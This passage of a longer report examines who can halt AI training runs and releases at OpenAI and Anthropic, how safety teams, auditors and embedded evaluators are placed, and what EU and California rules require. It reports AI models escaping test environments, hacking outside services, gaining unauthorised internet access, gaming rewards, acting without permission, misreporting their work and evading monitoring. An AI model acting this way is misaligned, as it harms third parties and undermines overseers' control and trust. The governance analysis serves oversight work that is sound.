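Central offices also tend to write rules that don't fit any particular unit's work. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, made this complaint about FDA's 2026 reorganisation, though he said he did not know its details. He told NOTUS that centralisation "often misses the contours of how work is actually done" (*The FDA Is Officially Codifying DOGE-Era Changes*). The checklist that one centre's safety staff refused to use may have been an example.

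However, safety staff can work close to a laboratory and still be independent of its managers. NASA's technical authorities work alongside the programmes they check, but those programmes do not fund their oversight. FDA could likewise leave safety staff in the centres, where researchers know them, and have headquarters pay and appraise them. Researchers might be a bit more guarded with staff who answer to headquarters, but a centre's managers could no longer tell those staff to leave the names off their inspection results.

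## Who can halt a training run or a release at an AI developer

At NASA, a manager who wants to waive a safety requirement needs a safety officer to agree. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have to decide whether to go ahead when someone thinks the work is unsafe. They can halt training runs, evaluations (tests of what a model can do), internal use by their own employees, and release to the public. In a training run, a model learns over weeks or months. Much of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

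A model can do harm before it is released, so the power to halt only the release is not enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Training is easier to halt than many laboratory experiments, such as a chemical reaction that may be lost entirely if the chemist walks away. AI developers save copies of the model as they go, so halting mostly loses them time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one case from February 2026, when the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy and changed the tasks. A halt can still be very expensive while the computers sit idle,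 and competitors may catch up.

### Who decides on paper

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise it. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and in 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*). The committee relies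 on company leaders to brief it on safety evaluations, so much of its information comes from the people it might have to overrule.

OpenAI added rules for training in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives guidelines for approving training runs. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own policies, which *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) summarises as they stood that year.

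| Rule | What it covers | Who recommends, decides and oversees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Release at the High level; development and release at the Critical level | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision and can delay a launch |
| OpenAI, monitoring system (August 2026) | Activity that monitors flag as a likely breach of a critical security boundary | The safety, security and research teams decide whether the alarm is false, and pause the activity if they can't tell |
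| OpenAI, training guidelines (September 2026) | Starting or continuing a frontier RL run | Senior leaders review the safety documents, and any one of them can veto the run; a board committee can read the documents |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | The response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold | Corporate bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, review and approve the plan |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | High-risk cases | The case goes up to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors |

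It is not always clear when these bodies have to be involved. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before release. But it says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that the group doesn't have to see all of them.

OpenAI makes a firmer commitment about outcomes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections that reduce the risk enough. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases.

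### Anthropic's change of mind about pausing

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It weakened this promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported the same month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

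The argument for the change is that one company's pause may not make the world safer if its competitors carry on. If the most careful developer stops for six months, a less careful one may end up with the most capable model. This is a serious argument, but it also gives a company a reason to carry on in nearly any close race, and the company's own executives estimate how far ahead it is.

Before the change, a safety researcher who thought Anthropic could not control a new model could point to the company's own promise as a reason to pause. Now they may have to persuade executives that a pause is worth losing ground to competitors. Gas workers in the focus groups on stopping work likewise valued having written policies to point to.

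Anthropic did halt some of its work later that year, after dropping the promise, but it did so by choice and could have decided not to.

### A veto for the head of safety

OpenAI's September guidelines would give its head of safety much more power than the Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group. They call for structured safety documents before any frontier RL run starts or continues, so a paused run would also need them before restarting. Ideally, the documents would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

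*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for the run prepares the safety case. Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond to it. Finally, senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the safety case if someone later discovers a problem that undermines it, such as a new security flaw.

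An individual veto is a big improvement on a majority vote. Suppose the head of safety would block a dangerous run 80% of the time, and two research leaders, who want the model, would each block it 20% of the time. If they decide independently, a majority vote would block the run about 30% of the time. If any one of the three can veto the run, the chance rises to about 87%.

Most of that protection comes from the head of safety. If the company replaced that person with someone as keen on the model as the research leaders, the chance would fall to 49%. The strength of the veto therefore depends on how independent its holder is, and 卜's account does not cover who could dismiss or overrule that person.

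Vetoes also block some safe runs. If each leader wrongly objects to one safe run in 20, the three together will hold up about one in seven. This may be acceptable if most objections lead to a few days of extra testing, but it would be a problem if each one delayed a model by months.

The head of safety can't personally check every detail of a training run, and the training team has an incentive to present its case favourably. The dissent report may help with this, because someone assigned to criticise the case doesn't have to volunteer for a conflict with colleagues. A dissenter from the same department may still go easy on people they work with every day, as professors on safety committees sometimes do.

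OpenAI also plans to hold the senior leaders of each run directly responsible for its safety case and incident response, and to assess their performance partly on this. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the recommendations into practice and expected to change them, so it is too early to judge whether anyone will use the veto against a run that the company badly wants.

### When an alarm stops the work

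A senior review takes too long if a model is already doing something dangerous. Under its August rules, OpenAI therefore monitors models during training and evaluation. When the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

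This reverses the usual burden of proof in stop-work policies, because staff must be sure there is no danger before they let the work continue. They also face less conflict, because a colleague annoyed by the pause can blame the alarm instead of them. In the September guidelines, OpenAI goes further and calls for training to pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

The weak point is that people can wrongly dismiss an alarm as false. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, including tasks that models could cheat on. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's demand for conclusive evidence should help, but the alert goes to the research team, among others, and that team may want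 the run to continue.

OpenAI's procedure may also be too slow. The company aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a possible problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate, so a model could have an hour to do damage. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" system that can stop further output from models in research within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This speeds up the shutdown itself, but someone still has to order it, and IT之家 does not report who may do so.

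Anthropic built an automatic stop into its evaluations. If its software detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action and ends the task without waiting for a human decision, then alerts a human.

### The halts of 2026

The best evidence of who can halt a training run or a release comes from actual halts. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in 2026 and explained their reasons in some detail in their own posts.

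| Halt | What prompted it | What had to happen first before work resumed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in RL on models intended for release; it held its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its new model Astra had Critical hacking ability | New safety and security requirements for training | Not named |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause in training its most capable models, ending 1 October | A research model got limited access to the internet | Tests of its defences, repairs, and a block on internet access | Not named |
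| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests found more deception and more unauthorised actions | Nothing specified; OpenAI dropped this version | Not named |
| Anthropic's pause in outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems | Outside testers had to commit to new safety practices | Not named |
| Anthropic's pause of several weeks in higher-risk RL tasks | The same incidents | New monitoring, with manual review for some tasks | Not named |

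The last column shows the most important gap in the public record. Both companies announce what "we" paused, without identifying who called the halt or who approved the restart. Executives must at least have accepted the larger halts, because nobody could stop a company's biggest training run without them noticing. But the posts don't show whether safety staff demanded a halt that executives resisted, or executives ordered it themselves.

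### OpenAI restarts, then stops again

The August pause began straight after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then reviewed each kind of work separately and let it resume when the company judged that safe. The pause was more targeted than the stand-down at Los Alamos, where nearly everything stopped at once.

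OpenAI's reasons for holding its largest run changed slightly. On 18 August, it said it was running smaller tests to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, OpenAI said it had restarted the run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

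OpenAI also published encouraging test results for Astra, but the restarted run was for future versions of the model. The company may well have had good evidence about that run too. Without a restart condition published in advance, however, outsiders cannot check whether the run met it or whether OpenAI relaxed it.

About three weeks after the restart, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Public reports do not connect this incident to the run that OpenAI had restarted in August, but the incident shows that the company's new precautions still had a gap.

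This time OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents (models that act on their own using software tools) try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get out and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

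These are much better grounds for restarting than a promise to be careful, because the tests could have failed and some did. But OpenAI designed the tests, did the repairs and decided when they were good enough. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By contrast, when a laboratory at the University of Michigan is formally stopped, the safety office has to verify the controls before the stop ends.

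### The release that OpenAI dropped

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to safety staff stopping a product. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less consistently honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

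Jain gave the public explanation, which suggests her team's findings mattered a lot, though a company may ask its head of safety to explain a decision that the chief executive made. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision was a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

If Altman is right, this decision was fairly easy. Customers don't want a model that lies about whether it finished their work, so safety staff and product managers had the same reason to reject it. OpenAI had also released the previous version less than a month earlier and planned to use the same underlying model for further training, so it didn't lose all of its investment. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but safety staff considered dangerous.

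Still, it is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release. OpenAI could have shipped the model and promised to fix it later, as software companies often do.

### Anthropic's quieter halts

By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating new training tasks faster than its staff could check them. In April, months before the summer's incidents, it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required each repaired task to pass a new certification before returning to training. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. This was a good time to stop because nobody outside the company had yet been harmed.

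The clearest example of protective staff overriding research comes from the same month. Anthropic says its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and that this effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams paused most new features, and some researchers left their usual work to help. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before it could return to its usual work.

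That is a lot of influence for a security team. The team had an advantage that other safety staff may lack, because executives worried about model theft can easily see why security serves the company's interests. Anthropic also didn't disclose in its post whether the team could have imposed the effort over the chief executive's objection.

After the July incidents, Anthropic initially halted hacking evaluations that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By the end of August, it had resumed those evaluations and most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk tasks remained paused, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic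 later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incidents.

Competition makes these decisions harder. OpenAI says its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before their models pass set capability levels. InfoCom reports that they left open how to enforce them. Common standards would also help safety staff, since executives could no longer object that a competitor would carry on.

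### What an ordinary employee can do

OpenAI's published rules give halting power to senior leaders, a board committee, teams that receive alerts and automatic systems. A researcher outside these groups can report a problem. The Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" as one way OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, after which response teams investigate and decide what to do. The ability to report is much weaker than a Berkeley Lab worker's right to halt a dangerous task.

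There is a reasonable argument against letting any employee stop a frontier training run. Suppose a halt costs $2 million a day. OpenAI's framework counts an incident as severe if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths. A one-day halt that would prevent a $1 billion accident is worth it if the chance of the accident is above 1 in 500, but few employees could estimate such a small chance with any confidence, and if hundreds of them could stop the run, it might never finish.

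Letting any researcher pause just the task that worries them for an hour, while someone on call investigates, would avoid most of this problem. The informal pause at Berkeley Lab works in much the same way. At the same made-up price, stopping the whole run for an hour would cost about $83,000, and stopping one task would presumably cost far less. OpenAI already accepts such halts when an automatic monitor triggers them.

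Employees would also need to know that they could use such a right safely. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They then published an open letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies, asking the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they warned the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly.

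OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, including a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI was judging its own conduct, and the researchers had an interest in how the public saw their dismissal. The public evidence is not enough to settle who was right.

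The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up about safety, even if OpenAI was justified. Proving that a training run is unsafe often requires sensitive information, and employees may not know exactly what they are allowed to share. OpenAI could reduce the fear of dismissal by writing down what staff may share with its board committee, and by letting someone outside management review any dismissal of an employee who has recently raised a safety concern.

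Formal protection would not remove the pressure to keep up with the launch schedule. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in an October essay that it rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He blamed the culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier halt that supports part of both accounts. Employees were already using a model internally when staff noticed it behaving in ways that the existing tests had missed. The company paused that use, then added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

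## Where AI safety teams sit and whom they answer to

OpenAI paused that model because somebody noticed its behaviour and someone with authority listened. Where a company puts its safety staff affects whether problems are noticed and whether someone with authority listens. A company can give safety staff their own research team, spread them among the groups that train models and build products, create an audit team that reports to the board of directors, or let outside evaluators work in its offices. It can also combine these arrangements.

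| Placement | What its staff see | What they can decide | Who sets their pay and computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety research team | The models they study, but less of the daily work on training and products | What research to do | The company's executives |
| Safety staff inside training and product groups | Daily work, including the shortcuts and deadlines | Technical fixes within the group | Usually the group's leader |
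| Internal audit | Records and staff across the company | What to examine and what to tell the board | The board |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever their agreement with the company allows | How to investigate and, under some agreements, what to publish | Their own employer sets their pay; the company supplies much of the computing |

A safety team's computing budget matters as much as its salaries. To test an idea for detecting deception in a model, a researcher has to train or run models on chips that product teams also want. A safety team with excellent staff but no chips is in much the same position as the FDA's safety office when it had no permanent inspectors.

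### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

In May 2024 both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported at the time, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into other groups to integrate their work more closely.

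Sam Altman later reaffirmed the 20% figure, but as a share for safety measures in general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This broader promise is easier to keep, because the company decides what counts as safety. Leike's team wanted chips for problems that no customer had yet. Under the broader promise, OpenAI could also count work such as checking that a chatbot refuses to help build a bomb, most of which it would have to do anyway before selling the chatbot.

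OpenAI has closed other teams since. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. In February 2026 it disbanded a small Mission Alignment team that was less than two years old and made its leader "chief futurist".

By autumn 2026, OpenAI had Saachi Jain's safety systems group, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. This structure is closer to product releases than the Superalignment team was, which can be an advantage. Jain gave the public explanation when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and a team that studied only future superintelligence would probably have less influence on an upcoming launch.

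When a company closes a safety team, the members may keep working on safety, but they lose a leader who can ask for a budget, and a broken promise becomes harder to notice. Anyone can ask whether the Superalignment team got the 20% of compute it was promised, but once the researchers are spread across a dozen groups, only the company can add up what they receive.

The Decoder reported that until May 2024, OpenAI had contract clauses that required departing employees to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted. Altman said OpenAI had removed them. Employees at fast-growing companies can have most of their wealth in stock, so such clauses could discourage them from criticizing the company even after they leave.

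### Product engineers on security duty

In April 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to a security effort. Researchers from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning joined them. This is the best-documented case of a developer moving ordinary staff into protective work. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their usual jobs.

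Anthropic says the results include fewer people and programs with standing access to systems holding its models or customer data, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. It also retired old configurations and tightened the isolated environments in which models run. Product engineers are good at this work, and a small security team could have spent years asking other groups to do it.

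The effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations run. Anthropic watched some of its high-risk evaluations live, but generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. In the incidents it disclosed on 30 July, its models got out through an outside organisation's test environment that someone had wrongly left connected to the internet. Engineers who knew Anthropic's own systems had little reason to look there.

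The move was also temporary. Engineers who return to a product team may bring better habits with them, but they go back to a manager who wants new features. Anthropic has not published figures on whether the returning engineers kept doing security work, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit will last.

Anthropic also has staff whose job is to criticise its own safety claims. In 2025 the company wrote a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and its Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote an internal review of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of the review, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a risk report in February 2026, METR again saw a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

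Criticising the company's report is a good use of a separate team, because its members know enough to find weak arguments and don't have to defend the report as their own. Sharing the criticism with outsiders also helps, because executives then can't quietly ignore it. But the team's members still work for the company.

### Auditors who report to the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a more independent version in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, instead of to the executives whose work they check. Under the profession's standards, the board also approves the chief auditor's appointment, pay and budget.

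Schuett uses a three-line model common in banking and industry. The first line is the people who create a risk and manage it day to day, such as a team training an AI model. The second is the specialists who advise and challenge them, and most AI safety teams would fit here. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two.

Under OpenAI's rule, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. An auditor could check this by picking 50 alarms from the past six months and reading the logs. If work had continued past the deadline in 15 cases without staff establishing that the alarm was false, the auditor would tell the board that staff had broken the rule 30% of the time. The auditor wouldn't need to know whether any of the models was dangerous, and the head of research couldn't shorten the report.

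Schuett sees three main benefits to having auditors. They could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. A more accurate picture would matter a lot at OpenAI, where the board's safety committee relies on company leaders to brief it.

He also admits that auditors slow things down, that executives can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practices. The last problem may be the worst for AI, because few people know how to both audit and train a large model, and those who do could earn a lot more training models. Auditors also don't normally have the power to halt anything. The board can act on an audit report, but it may not meet for weeks.

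Schuett's article draws mainly on experience in other industries and does not test internal audit at an AI developer. Internal audit has a mixed record in those industries. Large American banks had internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, and many nearly failed anyway.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access comes too late and is too limited. A model can do serious harm before release, while only the company's employees are using it. Much of the risk depends on facts that testers cannot learn from the model, such as whether the company monitors all uses of it. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

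Apollo does this kind of work for a living, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument fits the Hugging Face attack, in which the models broke out long before anyone could have tested a final version. Anthropic also admits that its own pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the July incidents. The auditors already worked at Anthropic, which suggests that access alone isn't enough to find every problem.

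Some evaluators started out as inside critics. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years there. She told Time, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. They had not settled who would pay, how much the evaluators could see or what they could publish. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

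### The terms at Anthropic

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right, because an evaluator whose parent company sells Claude to clients would lose money if it persuaded people that Claude was unsafe.

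METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

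Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but can require redactions in a few categories defined in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August, it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. METR is therefore far harder to weaken by withholding money than the FDA's safety office was. But Anthropic still controls access to its models, which METR needs to evaluate them.

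Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for the government, the bank cannot choose or remove them, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does.

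### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators.

| Evaluator | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
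| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; selected models and test results; no publishing of results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

These capable organisations are doing useful investigations, but they have less access than an employee would. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as Schuett's auditors would. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

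Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. The article discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. A university safety office would learn much less from an inspection if the principal investigator could choose both the inspector and the student who showed the inspector around.

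Under its terms, Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team routinely switches off a monitor to save time. If OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo would have to establish it from the logs before publishing it. One employee may be mistaken, which is a fair reason for the rule, but OpenAI has the most reason not to confirm the most sensitive claims.

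If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. The right gives OpenAI some reason not to hide things, because readers would know that something was missing.

Employees also have to be willing to talk. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators.

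Goodfire's independence is open to doubt for a different reason. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. The arrangement looks more like hiring a specialist contractor than bringing in an inspector, though OpenAI's researchers may still benefit a lot from Goodfire's work.

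Time is also limited. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Four months is much longer, but a team of six still can't examine everything and has to choose what to leave out.

Neither company has announced that evaluators can halt a training run or a release. Evaluators can embarrass a company or persuade its staff, and the better agreements also let them warn the public. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that the developers founded, writes that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them. The Forum has an interest in keeping decisions inside companies, but its claim is correct as long as evaluators lack the power to stop anything.

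*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside assessments, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's agreements fall far short of the top level because they let the company pick the interviewees, which an auditor who expected deception would not allow.

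### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Researchers have interviewed people who do related work, usually called "responsible AI" or "AI ethics", at ordinary technology companies. This work includes checking whether a product discriminates or invades privacy. The findings predate the current safety teams and concern less extreme risks, but the two jobs have a lot in common.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. The interviewees described incentives that conflicted with their work and a lack of accountability. Companies often acted only in reaction to outside pressure, such as bad publicity.

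For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people and found three main obstacles to ethics work at companies. The first was that companies organised everything around product launches, so ethics staff who raised a problem were holding up a launch. David Robinson made nearly the same complaint about OpenAI three years later.

The second obstacle was that companies rewarded measurable results, such as users gained, and prevented harms are hard to measure. At an annual review, a product manager can report that a feature attracted two million users, but someone who got a bad feature removed has no such figure to report.

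The third was reorganisation. Ethics staff had little formal power and relied on knowing whom to ask and who would listen, much as the coordinators at Eastern did. When the company rearranged its teams, they lost those relationships and had to start again. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams since 2023, so its safety staff could have suffered a large, hidden loss of this kind even if every researcher kept their job.

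Ali and colleagues conclude that individuals bear the risk of raising problems, and that this is worse for people from marginalised groups. Like the inspectors' accounts in the study of 236 laboratories, these interviews give only one side. The managers might have said that some objections were vague or came too late to be useful. Twenty-five interviews also can't show how common the problems are.

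Companies could also ask researchers to look for harms in their own projects. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 computing researchers in industry and designed an impact-assessment template with them, drawing on 16 more people with relevant experience. The researchers who fill in a template know the project best, but they also most want it to go ahead. A template is therefore better for identifying risks they haven't thought about than for getting them to disclose risks they would prefer not to mention.

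### What the rules require

The most detailed rules on internal structure are in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that develops the most capable models must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act if it doesn't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

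Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. A signatory could comply by making a board committee responsible for oversight and an internal audit function responsible for assurance, which is close to Schuett's proposal. Under that structure, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. This would rule out the arrangement at Texas City or in Monteiro's oil company, where safety staff answered to people with other priorities.

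Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. A promise of computing power is worth more in a document that regulators can ask about than in a blog post. But the code sets no percentage, so a company could argue that almost any amount is enough.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about structure. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it, but it lets them choose that governance. A company could put its safety team under the head of sales and still comply with this part of the law if it published an accurate description of the arrangement.

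The law does more to protect whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. The university stop-work policies at Michigan, Virginia Tech and Syracuse give students much weaker protection.

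Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. The directors therefore learn of a problem even if the employee's manager doesn't want them to.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies. An engineer who builds training tasks and notices something alarming might not, though California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of the law. Spreading safety work through a company could therefore leave some of the people who do it unsure whether SB 53 covers them.

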